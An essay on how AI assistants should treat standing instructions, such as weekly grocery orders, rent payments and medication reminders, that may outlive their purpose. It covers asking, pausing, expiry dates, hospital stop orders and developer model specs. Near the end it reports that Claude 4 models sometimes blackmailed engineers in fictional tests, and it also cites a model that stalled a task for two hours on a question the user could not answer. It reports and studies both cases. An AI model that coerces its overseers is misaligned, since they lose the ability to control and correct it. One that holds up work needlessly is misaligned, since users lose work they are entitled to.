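- **Ask about the instruction, not the suspected reason.** "Is this still for four people?" works equally well after a separation, a death or a move to university, and doesn't reveal what the assistant suspects.
- **Store the doubt without the diagnosis.** The assistant can record that an order needs confirming without adding "user may be ill" to its memory.

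Named conditions give the user the most control, but they cover only the changes the user thought of. A parent may well foresee a holiday, but few people setting up a grocery order will add a condition about their own death. An assistant that checks only the named conditions will miss the death unless deliveries start coming back or enough time passes that it asks whether to continue.

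## Once it notices a change, should the assistant continue, ask, pause or stop?

Suppose that two days before the Friday grocery order, an assistant reads an email about a child's university room. It could order for four because the instruction specifies four people, order for three because the purpose is to feed whoever lives at home, or ask the parent. These approaches lead to the same order in most weeks and differ only after a relevant change.

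### Words, purpose and present wishes

An assistant that follows an instruction as worded until the user changes it is predictable. The parent knows that the order is for four and can plan around it. If the assistant sometimes adjusted the order, the parent would have to keep checking it, which would use up the attention the instruction was supposed to save. Following the wording also leaves decisions with the user. OpenAI has a similar reason for training its models to follow instructions even when some people would disagree with the result. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that if models obeyed only the instructions OpenAI thought good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

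But the parent ordered for the four people who lived at home at the time, and never decided to buy food for someone who has moved out. An assistant that follows only the wording relies on the user to notice each change and update the instruction, but instructions become outdated because users forget to do that.

Following the purpose is closer to what a good human assistant does. A housekeeper who hears that the child has left buys less food. Knowing the purpose also helps the assistant decide what to do when it can't reach the parent. But the assistant usually has to guess the purpose. The order might be meant to feed the household, to stop teenagers living on takeaways, or to have enough food in the house when a grandmother visits on Sundays, and a child's departure affects each of these differently. Even a correct guess can lead to paternalism, for example if the assistant replaces the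 frozen pizzas with vegetables because the parent once mentioned eating better. A widely used model could make the same mistake in every household with a similar order, whereas a housekeeper would annoy only one family.

The remaining approach is to follow the user's present wishes and ask when they are unclear. An instruction has authority only because the user wants the assistant to follow it, and the user is usually still around to consult. The answer may also include something the assistant couldn't have found out, such as that the child comes home every weekend and eats a lot. The main objection is that questions take up the user's attention, and asking achieves nothing if nobody replies. Present wishes can also be passing impulses, which some instructions are meant to guard against.

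### Instructions meant to outlast a change of mind

Suppose a user asks the assistant to move £200 into savings every payday because they know they would otherwise spend it. Later they tell the assistant they would love a new sofa but never have any money. If the assistant treated this as a change of mind and paused the transfer, it would defeat the purpose of the instruction. Even asking "Do you still want to save this month?" would bring back the temptation the user was trying to avoid.

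Suppose the user loses their job and the £200 transfer to savings now overdraws their current account at 36% interest a year, while the savings earn 3%. Each transfer then costs £6 a month in interest and earns 50p. The user wanted protection from impulse spending and probably never considered borrowing money to save it, so the assistant should raise the problem before the next transfer.

The assistant can therefore consider whether the user had this kind of change in mind when giving the instruction. The user who set up the savings transfer anticipated temptation but not unemployment, and the user who set up the grocery order probably didn't anticipate any change. If the user says "cancel the transfer", though, the assistant should cancel it. It might mention the original reason once, but it shouldn't argue unless the user asked in advance for a waiting period.

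An advance medical directive is a harder case, because people write one for a time when they can no longer decide for themselves. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as remarkably happy. He imagined that, while still well, she had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. Should doctors now let her die of a treatable illness?

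Dworkin argued that respecting Margo's autonomy means honouring the document. People have an interest in enjoying their experiences, but they also have what he called "critical interests", which come from their convictions about what makes a whole life good. Autonomy lets people shape their lives according to those convictions. Margo can no longer do that, so no later decision has replaced her earlier one.

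The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that the healthy Margo couldn't know what her life with dementia would be like. Patients who can still decide often change their minds as they learn more about an illness, and a binding directive takes away the chance to do so. Dresser also doubted that most people care as much about the overall shape of their lives as Dworkin assumed. She thought Margo's present enjoyment of her life should count for more than a document written by someone who had never been in her position.

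Dworkin and Dresser were arguing about a person who can no longer reconsider earlier instructions, so neither view justifies an assistant in holding a capable user to an old one. But Dresser's point about ignorance applies more widely. A parent who sets up a grocery order knows little about what the household's circumstances will be in two years, and probably gave them far less thought than people give a medical directive.

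The dispute matters more directly if a user develops dementia while an assistant is managing their money. Suppose they set up a monthly gift to a hospice years ago and now want the money to go to someone they met online last week. Dworkin's view favours the hospice. Dresser gives more weight to what the user enjoys and needs now, which doesn't necessarily include giving money to a stranger. An assistant can't judge the user's capacity from a few messages, but it can hold the new payment and refer the matter to anyone the user appointed under a power of attorney.

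### What developers ask of their models

The documents Anthropic and OpenAI publish on how their models should behave both reject the extremes of literal obedience and free interpretation. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". In its example, a user who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them. By the same reasoning, Claude would mention that the groceries are still for four without changing the number. The constitution also says that users have the right to make decisions about their own lives, and that Claude should care about their wellbeing "without being paternalistic".

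Askell and colleagues recognise that waiting for a person during a long autonomous task can take a lot of time. They want Claude to reduce these delays where it can, for example by asking a question and continuing with other work, or by making choices that people can easily see and reverse. Stopping for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive step. If Claude notices that no human knows a process is still running, it may bring the work to an orderly close, or at least seek someone's attention before continuing.

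That last piece of guidance nearly describes a forgotten standing instruction, but it would be a bad rule for rent, because in most months a tenant doesn't think about the payment and would be horrified if it stopped. These passages deal with long tasks rather than repeated ones, so Claude has to work out how they apply to an order that is completed every Friday and due again a week later.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI (2025) had already asked models to consider which of their actions depended on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask where appropriate. The new version explains more fully how to treat that intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human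 intent and oversight.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the Spec's guidance on this question. According to the Spec, a model that follows instructions only literally fails people in cases they did not fully anticipate, but a model that privately decides what someone really wants substitutes its own judgment for theirs. The model may predict what a user would choose on reflection, and should check when it expects them to regret a request, but it should not treat that prediction "as a decision the user has already made". An assistant that strongly suspects the parent would prefer an order for three therefore has a reason to raise the matter, but the suspicion alone does not give it permission to change the order.

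The Spec does include a recurring task. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the Spec's example of an agent that pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. This is sensible, but it's an easy case because new bank details are a familiar sign of fraud and the agent can see them on the bill. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have such clear answers that they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A harder example would be an ordinary electricity bill, with the usual bank details, for a flat the user has moved out of.

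Cornelißen also reports a rule that preferences inferred from context must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. Read strictly, this would put a "for four" instruction given 14 months ago ahead of anything the assistant inferred from yesterday's email. Asking the parent avoids the conflict, because the answer is a new explicit instruction. It is uncertain how far the Spec will change behaviour, since Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

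Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, puts human control above finishing a task. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. These provisions cover a user who tells the assistant to stop, but they don't help much with a recurring order that nobody has mentioned for a year.

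### From running to stopping

An assistant that suspects a change can respond in five main ways. The table lists them roughly in order of how far they depart from the instruction, using the case of the child who may have left home.

| Response | What happens on Friday | If the child hasn't left |
|---|---|---|
| Run and report | The shop delivers for four, and the parent gets a note that the order hasn't changed | The parent has read an unnecessary note |
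| Run a reduced version | The shop delivers for three | The family is a little short of food |
| Ask with a stated default | The assistant follows the answer, or the announced default if there is none | The parent has answered an unnecessary question |
| Pause | Nothing arrives until the parent decides | The family has to shop, but can restart the order |
| Stop | Nothing arrives, this week or later | The family has to shop and set up the order again |

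An assistant that asks the user what to do also needs a default in case no answer comes, and that default should stay within what the user has already authorised. If a parent has a standing food order for four, the assistant can say, "Unless I hear from you, I'll order for four as usual." It shouldn't say, "Unless I hear from you, I'll switch you to a meal-kit subscription," because that treats silence as consent to something the parent never requested.

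An assistant has reason to pause before a run that can't be undone, especially if a short delay would do little damage. But missing a run can also do irreversible harm. Someone who depends on regular insulin deliveries could be in serious danger if an assistant held the order over a vague doubt. Askell and colleagues argue that unhelpfulness is never automatically safe. This is especially true of standing instructions, because people stop making other arrangements once they rely on one.

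More drastic responses should require stronger evidence. An unopened confirmation might justify a note to the parent, while a returned delivery and a change-of-address email together would justify holding the next order. Stopping requires stronger evidence than pausing. Both prevent Friday's delivery, but a paused order can easily restart, so the assistant gains almost nothing by stopping it on a guess. It should stop when the user says so, when the instruction's end condition is met, or when it knows the user's authority has ended and nobody else can take over the instruction.

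The effects on other people can be a reason to continue or to pause. Children rely on the groceries and landlords on the rent, while a report sent to the wrong person could expose customers' data. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's new Spec, acting with care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected.

The right choice often depends on whether the assistant can reach the user. If the parent can answer before the shop's deadline, the assistant can ask about a doubt it would otherwise have to settle alone. If the parent can't, the assistant has to compare the harm of carrying out the instruction with the harm of skipping it, as in Horvitz's method.

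### Four cases

Suppose a parent with a standing grocery order for a family of four goes into hospital on Wednesday and doesn't answer messages. Three people at home still need to eat, so the assistant should place Friday's order and leave a short note for the parent to read later. If the other parent shares the account, the assistant could ask them whether the basket still suits, without mentioning the hospital. The order may be a third too large, but that is better than leaving the family without food.

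If the same patient lives alone, the assistant should pause the order, because the food would spoil. It shouldn't stop the order, since someone coming home from hospital may not be well enough to shop. The right response to the same hospital email depends on who else is at home, which the assistant probably can't tell from the email.

An assistant reminds a user every morning to take 10 mg of a blood-pressure drug. A pharmacy email then says that 5 mg tablets are ready. The doctor may have halved the dose, or the pharmacy may have supplied smaller tablets and the user should take two. Changing the reminder to 5 mg could lead the user to take half the prescribed dose, while leaving it at 10 mg could lead them to take double.

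Cancelling the reminder would be no safer, because suddenly stopping some blood-pressure drugs, such as beta blockers, can cause chest pain or even a heart attack in people with coronary heart disease. The best response is to send the reminder at eight without the dose, since the reminder is probably still useful but the dose may be wrong. It should tell the user that the latest pharmacy message lists a different tablet strength and that they should follow the current prescription label or check with the pharmacist. If the doctor has replaced the drug with another, the reminder should also leave out the old drug's name so that the user doesn't take both.

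Suppose a tenant has told the assistant to pay their rent each month but hasn't opened the assistant for six weeks, and the rent is due on the first. They may be busy, ill, dead or using another assistant. Silence alone is weak evidence that they have moved out, while a missed payment could bring a fee and several could lead to eviction. The assistant should pay, report the payment, and try to reach the tenant another way they have approved.

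Pia Farrenkopf's case shows why an assistant should do more than keep paying when a user goes silent. Her automatic payments helped hide her death for years. But stopping a tenant's rent to find out whether they are alive would be cruel, because tenants who are only ill or travelling could be evicted. An assistant can keep paying while trying harder to reach the tenant. If the tenant has named someone to call after a long silence, the assistant can call that person without disclosing anything else. If they haven't, any attempt to alert a relative would intrude on the tenant's privacy, and it's hard to say how long an assistant should wait before doing so.

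Now suppose the landlord's bank details change as well. As in the Model Spec's example, the assistant should hold that payment and ask. Rent that arrives two days late is usually easier to put right than £900 sent to a fraudster. The assistant should do this even though the tenant is silent, but it should treat the matter as urgent because the harm from holding the rent grows each week.

Suppose an employee's assistant sends a sales report to a colleague's private email address every Monday, and the colleague leaves for a competitor. Sending the next report could irreversibly disclose confidential figures, while missing one would do the former colleague no harm. The assistant should therefore hold the email, even if the evidence that the colleague has left is only moderately strong, and ask the employee who should receive the report now.

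The assistant can still produce the report and save it as a draft, in case a successor needs the figures, but it shouldn't choose the successor. The colleague's automatic reply might say "Please send everything to my replacement" and give a new address. That reply comes from someone who no longer works there, or possibly from someone pretending to be them. Mowshowitz lists third-party manipulation among the new Model Spec's sources of risk, and a fake reply would be an easy way to attempt it. If the employee replies that nobody reads the report anymore, the assistant should stop producing it.

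### How to ask

A good question includes what has changed or no longer seems to fit, what will happen if the user doesn't answer, and how long they have. For the groceries, the assistant could write: "Friday's order is still for four people. Would three be better? If I don't hear from you by 6 p.m. on Thursday, I'll order for four as usual." The parent can answer this with one word. The message leaves out the reason for asking, so it also works on a shared account. In a private message, a reason such as "Your calendar has you in Lisbon on Friday" can help the user answer quickly.

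The deadline for a reply should come from the task. If the shop accepts changes until 8 p.m. on Thursday, a question sent at 7:55 gives the user almost no time to answer. The default should be chosen with the same care, and it will differ between cases. If nobody answers, the assistant should order the groceries for four but continue to hold the sales report.

Willison quotes an example of what to avoid from Theo Browne's review of GPT-6.2 Astra. Browne had asked the model to make a new level for the game *Outer Wilds*. Two hours later, the task was blocked, waiting for him to say which of two video file names another part of the model's own system was using. Browne had no way of knowing. A question is useful only if the user can answer it better than the assistant can, and this one also held up the work.

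*Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a background task should keep its own record of the goal, constraints, current state, available actions and history, so that a returning user can understand it without rereading a conversation. Questions about decisions that can wait stay with the task until the user comes back. For more urgent decisions, the agent should make the question more prominent, taking into account the consequences of delay and what the user is doing.

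Jin and colleagues built a desktop prototype called Orvlet to illustrate this. Each task appears as a small label at the edge of the screen, and the label fades after three seconds if nothing needs attention. When Orvlet needs information, it shows a question there without moving the user's cursor. The question stays until the user reads or dismisses it. Users can make routine changes with buttons. A grocery version could offer "three", "four" and "skip this week" so that the parent doesn't have to write a reply.

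The Orvlet prototype shows that such an interface is possible, but Jin and colleagues did not test it with users, so we don't know whether it helps people miss fewer important questions. Its example tasks, such as playing music, showing two time zones and comparing share prices, also have lower stakes than most of the cases above, and ignoring them for an afternoon would do little harm. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't solved the problem of several tasks needing attention at once. Grouping the questions reduces interruptions, but an urgent question may then sit unread among trivial ones.

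They also warn that an ignored notification doesn't necessarily mean the user wants silence. A parent may miss two messages just because the week is busy, which would be a poor reason for the assistant to stop asking. But repeating a question that the parent has read and chosen not to answer is nagging. If the assistant can tell that nobody has opened the message, it has a better reason to try again.

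A question about a repeated task also goes out of date. "Should Friday's order be for three?" can stay on the screen until Thursday evening, but by Saturday the order has arrived, and a parent who taps "three" may think they have changed it. The assistant should replace the question with one about the next delivery, such as "Last Friday's order was for four. Should this week's be for three?" Otherwise a parent who comes back after a month could find four questions about the same groceries, three of them about past deliveries.

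## How can a standing instruction be set up so that it does not outlive its purpose?

A parent setting up a standing grocery order is thinking about it and can answer questions, which may not be true again for a year. Setup is therefore an easy time to decide when the order should end and what the assistant should do if nobody replies. Most of the safeguards available then also work without the assistant reading anyone's email for signs of a change.

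### Six safeguards

An instruction with an expiry date lapses after that date unless the user renews it. On a review date, the assistant asks whether to continue the instruction and keeps running it while waiting for an answer. The other safeguards limit the runs, check something before each run, or react to the user's silence.

| Safeguard | In the grocery example | If the user does nothing | How it can fail |
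|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The order lapses on 31 August unless the parent renews it | Orders stop | The family still needed the food |
| Review date | On 1 September, the assistant asks if the order is still right | Orders continue | The parent ignores the question |
| Spending or run limit | No order costs more than £120, and after 12 orders the assistant asks again | Orders continue up to the limit | The waste stays below the limit |
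| Condition checked before each run | The assistant skips the order if the calendar shows the family away | The calendar decides | Nobody entered the holiday |
| Advance notice | The parent sees the basket a day ahead and can cancel | The order goes ahead | The parent stops reading the notices |
| Suspension for inactivity | The order pauses after four unopened confirmations | Orders stop | The parent ignored them because the orders were fine |

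If the user doesn't reply, an instruction with an expiry date or a suspension rule stops, while one with a review date or advance notice continues. The choice should depend on whether stopping a wanted instruction or continuing an unwanted one would do more harm. A daily list of flats to rent can lapse without much harm, so an expiry date suits it. A family's food order needs a review date, or at least a warning well before it expires.

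Limits restrict how much the user can lose after a change in circumstances, although they don't detect the change. With a £120 cap on each order and a limit of 12 orders, the parent can lose at most £1,440 before the assistant asks again. A cap can also go out of date. If prices rise and the usual basket goes from £118 to £121, an assistant that treats the cap as a reason to cancel will leave the family without food because the order is £1 over the cap.

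A standing instruction that depends on a condition needs a rule for when the assistant can't check that condition. For example, if a grocery order depends on the user's calendar and the calendar connection breaks, the assistant could order as usual or hold the order. Ordering is the better default for groceries, but it is better to hold a confidential report when the condition for sending it can't be checked.

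Whether an assistant suspends a standing instruction for inactivity depends on what counts as activity. If it counts any use of the app, it will keep ordering groceries for a parent who chats with it every day, even if nobody has eaten the groceries for a month, but will stop ordering for a parent who never opens the app because the deliveries are fine.

### Catheters that stay in too long

Hospitals have tested reminders and expiry dates for urinary catheters, which stay in by default. Usually a doctor has to notice the catheter, realise that the patient no longer needs it and write an order before a nurse removes it, according to the US government review *Reducing Unnecessary Urinary Catheter Use* (AHRQ, 2013). Staff often forget the catheter is there, and each extra day raises the risk of infection.

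A reminder might be a daily checklist or a sticker on the patient's chart. A stop order goes further and makes the catheter order expire, for example after 24 to 48 hours, unless a doctor renews it. Some hospitals also let nurses remove catheters without asking a doctor, although some nurses were uncomfortable doing so.

Meddings and colleagues (2010), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis*, pooled 14 studies, nine of reminders and five of stop orders. Infections per 1,000 days of catheter use fell by 52%, and patients had a catheter for 2.61 fewer days on average, a 37% reduction. The hospital guidance *Strategies to prevent catheter-associated urinary tract infections in acute-care hospitals* cites a systematic review that found a 53% fall in the infection rate.

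The pooled results don't show whether stop orders work better than reminders. The reduction in catheter time was statistically significant only for stop orders, but the estimated reduction for reminders was about five times as large and much less certain. AHRQ treats stop orders as the stronger measure because staff can easily ignore a reminder, which is plausible. Its review also included studies that compared a hospital before and after a change, so other improvements in care may explain part of the benefit.

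There is less evidence about catheters that staff removed too early. Only four of the 14 studies reported how often patients needed a new catheter, and the rates were low with or without reminders and stop orders. None of the 12 later studies that AHRQ found reported on this kind of harm.

### Treatment that stops too early

Stop orders are riskier for antibiotics, because a patient who still needs the drug may miss doses. Dutcher, Yeager and colleagues studied three University of Pennsylvania hospitals where orders for antibiotics and similar drugs expired after seven days (*Assessing an intervention to improve the safety of automatic stop orders*, 2020). Doctors could choose a 90-day order for some drugs, mostly those used to prevent infections, but rarely did.

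From November 2015, pharmacists reviewed every order that had just expired and contacted the doctor if the lapse looked accidental. They contacted doctors 401 times over 13 months, and doctors reordered the same drug in 295 cases. Fifty-nine contacts concerned high-risk conditions, such as sepsis, and doctors reordered the drug in 52 of those. Some patients would probably have got their next dose anyway, so 295 is not a count of missed treatments.

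The hospitals also trained doctors to use the 90-day version. After both changes, missed doses of one preventive antibiotic fell from 8.4% to 6.2%, though the study had no control group. Dutcher and colleagues also cite a 1991 report that a stop-order policy accidentally ended six antibiotic treatments within a year. Four of the patients stayed in hospital longer, and the interruption may have contributed to one death.

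Shorter limits may be safe if a hospital chooses carefully where to apply them. Oliver, Quinn and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Four-Day Automatic-Stop Orders on the Duration of Antibiotic Treatment*, studied a community hospital with a four-day limit on antibiotics that did not apply to preventive treatment or serious infections such as meningitis. The median course fell from 6.2 days to 5, and the researchers found no safety concerns, but the study, with 362 patients, was too small to rule out rare harms.

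The Pennsylvania pharmacists saw a drug order only after it had expired, and each contact took them five to ten minutes. An assistant can ask about a grocery order a week before it expires, when an answer can still prevent a missed delivery. The hospitals also had trouble because one seven-day limit covered both short treatments and drugs that patients needed for months. An AI product that gave every task the same expiry date would have the same problem.

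### How little silence says about consent

Most subscriptions renew until the customer cancels, so sellers can treat a customer's silence as consent. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) tested this by studying customers who get a new payment card. These customers usually have to give the subscription service their new card details, and if they do nothing, the subscription ends.

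The researchers used records from a large US card network to follow 635,021 subscriptions to ten services, including entertainment, security and newspapers. All the customers had replaced their card 6, 12 or 18 months after signing up. In the two months around the replacement, the services lost about 8% of their original subscribers a month, compared with 2% a month at other times. Customers' grocery and petrol spending on the account soon returned to its earlier level, which suggests that they had not just moved their spending to another card.

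Einav and colleagues estimated that subscribers had, on average, an 18% chance of considering whether to keep paying in any given month, with a range from 4.5% to 50% across the ten services. Someone who no longer wants a service has about a 30% chance of going six months without considering whether to cancel at the average rate, and a 76% chance at the lowest rate. Six months without a cancellation is therefore some evidence that a customer is satisfied with the average service, but very little evidence for the service with the lowest rate.

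In this model, inattention increased the sellers' revenue by 87% on average, and by between 14% and 230% for individual services. The average increase was 120% in a second model, which assumed that customers were paying attention but found it a nuisance to cancel or enter new card details. The data can't separate the two explanations, although Einav and colleagues think inattention probably matters more.

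Strulov-Shlain points out in *Discussion* that the reason someone hasn't made a change affects which remedy will help. A parent who has forgotten about the grocery order needs a reminder, while one who keeps putting off the change needs an easier way to make it. A question with reply buttons would help both.

Requiring a fresh decision every six months would remove 45% of the extra revenue in the inattention model and 48% in the other model. Both estimates assume that prices and the number of sign-ups stay the same, which they might not. Einav and colleagues cite an experiment in which fewer people subscribed to a European newspaper when the subscription renewed automatically, so customers partly foresee that they will forget to cancel.

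Forcing people to decide also ends some subscriptions they want. About 20% of accounts that left a service for at least two months came back within the 25-month study period. Some of those customers may have changed their minds, but others may have lost the service only because they hadn't updated their card. Losing a streaming service for two months is a small annoyance, but a similar lapse in rent payments could lead to eviction.

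### Notice before every payment

India requires several safeguards for recurring payments by card, prepaid account or UPI, its instant payment system. The current rules, the Reserve Bank of India's *Digital Payments* (2026), took effect on 21 April 2026 and replaced eight earlier circulars. They call the customer's standing permission an "e-mandate" and work as follows:

1. The customer registers the mandate with an extra authentication step, such as a one-time code. The mandate must state how long it is valid. If the amount can vary, the customer can set a maximum.
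2. At least 24 hours before each payment, the card issuer or payment provider sends a notice with the merchant's name, the amount and the reason. The customer can cancel that payment or the whole mandate.
3. Payments above ₹15,000 need the extra authentication step again. For insurance premiums, mutual funds and credit card bills, the threshold is ₹100,000.
4. After each payment, the customer gets another notice, which explains how to complain.

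Automatic top-ups for road tolls and transit cards are exempt from the advance notice, presumably because they are frequent and small.

The rules would catch a subscription that suddenly became much more expensive, but a forgotten payment of ₹500 a month would continue for as long as the mandate was valid, unless the customer acted on one of the notices. Cancelling requires the extra authentication step, which prevents a stranger from cancelling someone's insurance but makes a small payment harder to stop than to let through. Other spending limits the customer has set do not apply to these payments.

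After feedback, the Reserve Bank of India also added a clause that lets issuers transfer mandates to a replacement card. This prevents accidental lapses, but it also means that cardholders no longer have to decide again whether to keep each subscription, a decision that led many American subscribers to cancel.

According to the law firm Khaitan & Co (2026), the central bank had to clarify the rules in October 2021 after problems with the timing and content of the notices and with how customers opted out. The best evidence of whether the notices work would be how often customers cancel after receiving one, but the rules don't require anyone to publish that figure. Because a notice is a reminder, it may well lose its effect as people get used to it, as hospital alarms do.

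Google's Agent Payments Protocol, first published in September 2025, applies a similar idea to purchases by AI agents. In its original version, a user could sign a mandate that described in plain language what the agent was allowed to buy and set an expiry time. A payment company can check that time without knowing anything about the user's life. The expiry time would prevent an agent from buying groceries indefinitely under an old permission, but it wouldn't show whether a child had left home before then.

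### What current assistants offer

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has the clearest expiry rule. A user can ask it to repeat a task during a working session, such as checking every few minutes whether a program has finished building. According to Anthropic, these recurring tasks expire seven days after the user creates them. Each one runs a final time and then deletes itself, which limits how long "a forgotten loop can run".

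Seven days suits this kind of task, because a build rarely takes a week and the programmer can easily start the check again. But the limit doesn't cap the number of runs. A weekly task would run only once or twice before it expired, while a forgotten task set to run every minute could run up to 10,080 times and use a lot of computing power.

When Claude Code chooses the interval itself, it can also end a loop early once the task is complete. If Claude neither schedules another run nor ends the loop, the software tries once more about 20 minutes later, then ends the loop unless Claude schedules another run. For work that should last longer, Anthropic directs users to its cloud and desktop tasks. Those suit a weekly grocery order better, but the seven-day safeguard doesn't cover them.

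The agent OpenClaw takes almost the opposite approach. Its *Standing orders* describes standing orders as "permanent operating authority" for a programme of work. Each order specifies what the agent may do, what triggers it, which actions need approval, and when the agent should stop and ask for help. In an example for managing finances, the agent alerts the owner immediately to any item above $500. The format has no field for an expiry or review date, but the orders are plain text, so users can add one.

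OpenClaw recommends keeping the orders in a file that the agent loads at the start of every session. This should help prevent the kind of failure Summer Yue had, but it also means that the agent will load any outdated order every time. The guide tells users to update their orders as their needs change and to review the agent's logs weekly. However, the weekly review is meant to check that the agent is following the orders, so it may miss an outdated order that the agent is following correctly.

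In another of OpenClaw's examples, the owner reviews all social media posts for the first 30 days, after which the agent has "standing approval". This makes sense for checking whether the agent writes well, because the owner learns most about that in the first few weeks. But the order is least likely to be out of date in its first month, so the owner stops checking just as that risk starts to grow. A short review every few months would guard against both poor writing and an outdated order better than a month of reviewing every post followed by no review at all.

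ChatGPT pauses some tasks automatically, but descriptions of the rule differ. The Decoder reports that tasks pause if the user goes inactive, whereas CMOtech refers to unattended tasks pausing after a period of inactivity. If a parent uses ChatGPT every day but never looks at the grocery order, the order would continue under the first rule but pause under the second.

Limits on the number of tasks can also prompt users to review old ones. When users reach ChatGPT's limit, OpenAI tells them to pause or delete an active task, or wait for one to finish, before creating another. The Plus plan allowed five active tasks when the scheduling page launched in June, so its users may have to review theirs fairly often. Gemini Spark allows 50, so most of its users will probably never need to. According to Google, users can't edit or resume a schedule once Spark marks it as complete, so a finished task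 can't restart by accident.

Google's ordinary Gemini app may also switch off tasks that the user ignores. A speaker in a webinar hosted by Cumulus Global said that Gemini turned off their daily inbox check after they hadn't opened the results for about two weeks. This is one person's experience, but turning off a summary that nobody reads seems reasonable.

In Gemini Enterprise, Google's product for companies, the login credentials behind scheduled agents expire every 14 days, and the user must refresh them to keep the schedules running, according to Google Cloud's *Schedule chat agent executions*. Google does this for privacy and security. The expiry also stops an employee's agents within two weeks if the employee leaves and nobody refreshes the credentials.

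The fortnightly refresh is a weak review of the instructions themselves. A single button renews the schedules for all of a user's agents, so an employee can extend a dozen old tasks without reading any of them. Asking about one task at a time would take longer, but it would give better evidence of whether the user still wants each one.

### Rewriting the grocery instruction

The original instruction was "Every Friday, order the usual groceries for four, up to £120." A more durable version might read:

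> Make sure everyone living at home has food for the week. At the moment, that means the usual groceries for four, delivered every Friday. Never buy anything that contains peanuts. If the basket comes to more than £120, leave out some snacks. On Thursday evening, before you order, check the family calendar. If we're all away on Friday, skip that week. If you can't open the calendar, order as usual. If a delivery comes back, hold the next one and ask me. At the start of every other month, beginning in September, ask me whether the order is still right. If I don't answer within a week, ask Sam. Keep ordering in the meantime, but pause if neither of us has answered after four weeks.

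Sam is the other parent. The new version states the purpose first, so if the assistant learns that a child has moved out, it has a reason to mention that the order is still for four. Each check also has a default, so the assistant knows what to do if nobody answers or a connection fails.

A review every two months is close to the seven-week interval that the earlier check-in formula gave for £9 of surplus food a week. The first review is in September because a child might leave for university then. The instruction doesn't include a weekly notice because the parent would have nothing to decide in most weeks and would soon stop reading the notices.

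| What changes | What happens under the new instruction | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The family moves in with relatives | The assistant holds the next order once a delivery comes back | The driver leaves the food on the doorstep, so orders continue until the next review |
| One child leaves home | The parent corrects the number at the next review | The family wastes up to nine weeks of surplus food, worth about £80 |
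| The family is abroad for two weeks | The assistant skips two orders and then resumes | Nobody put the trip in the calendar |
| The parent is in hospital | Orders continue, and Sam gets the next review question if the parent doesn't answer | The family's needs change before the review |
| The parent dies | Orders pause if nobody answers the review | The assistant may keep spending the parent's money for about three months |
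| The shop replaces a product | The assistant rejects anything that lists peanuts | Someone has an allergy that the instruction doesn't mention |

The parent's death is still the hardest case. If the parent dies just after a review, the assistant won't ask again for two months, and the orders may continue for another four weeks after that. This is a much shorter time than in Pia Farrenkopf's case, but the assistant could still spend up to about £1,560. Sam might also answer "yes, keep ordering" without mentioning the death. Under the US rule, that answer wouldn't renew the dead parent's permission to use the card, so Sam would need to set up a new order with another means of payment.

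The four-week rule has a drawback too, because the groceries will eventually stop arriving if both parents are merely busy and ignore the question. They would notice quickly and could restart the order, so this is probably acceptable in order to limit how long it can run with nobody in charge. A household that couldn't easily shop for itself should name a third person for the assistant to ask before the order pauses.

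Few people will write more than a hundred words to order groceries, so an assistant could draft most of the instruction from the parent's original sentence. It would need to ask only who the food is for, whether anyone has allergies, and whom to contact if the parent doesn't reply. The draft could include a review date by default, since people who forget to cancel a subscription are unlikely to remember to set a review date themselves.

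Ordinary software should enforce as much of the instruction as possible. A payment setting can block an order above £120 even if the model misreads the instruction, and a scheduler can send the review question on the right day. If a product has no field for a review date, the user can create a second recurring task that asks the question, though this would use one of the three tasks allowed on a free ChatGPT account. The software also has to record when it sent the question and whether anyone replied, because an assistant that opens a new session for each run may otherwise be unable to work out when the four weeks are up.

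## How can assistants be trained to ask or stop at the right time?

Even a carefully written grocery order can't cover everything that might happen to a family in two years, so an assistant also needs good judgement for the cases it leaves out. Developers mostly try to teach this judgement through two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

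### Does ordinary training favour carrying on?

One hypothesis is that common training methods produce assistants that keep following instructions by default. Training episodes are usually short, the task stays valid throughout, and the model earns reward by completing it. A model that was never trained on outdated instructions has had no chance to learn when it should stop following them.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer questions about financial tables. About a sixth of the questions were ambiguous, for example because the user didn't say which of two years they meant. When the reward depended only on the final answer, the model asked for clarification in just 8.7% of the ambiguous cases, even though a simulated user could have replied.

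But the model had this habit before reinforcement learning. A version fine-tuned on example conversations never asked questions, so rewarding correct answers slightly increased how often it asked. The original model did ask, but it was bad at judging when. Given the choice, it asked for clarification on 41% of the clear questions and 33% of the ambiguous ones.

Assistants may follow stale instructions because nobody has trained them on such cases, even if rewards for completion do little harm. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap when it investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests. It considered whether the rewards in training had encouraged the blackmail, but concluded that the main cause was safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools. If a similar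 gap explains why assistants follow stale instructions, developers would need to add the missing cases more than change the rewards.

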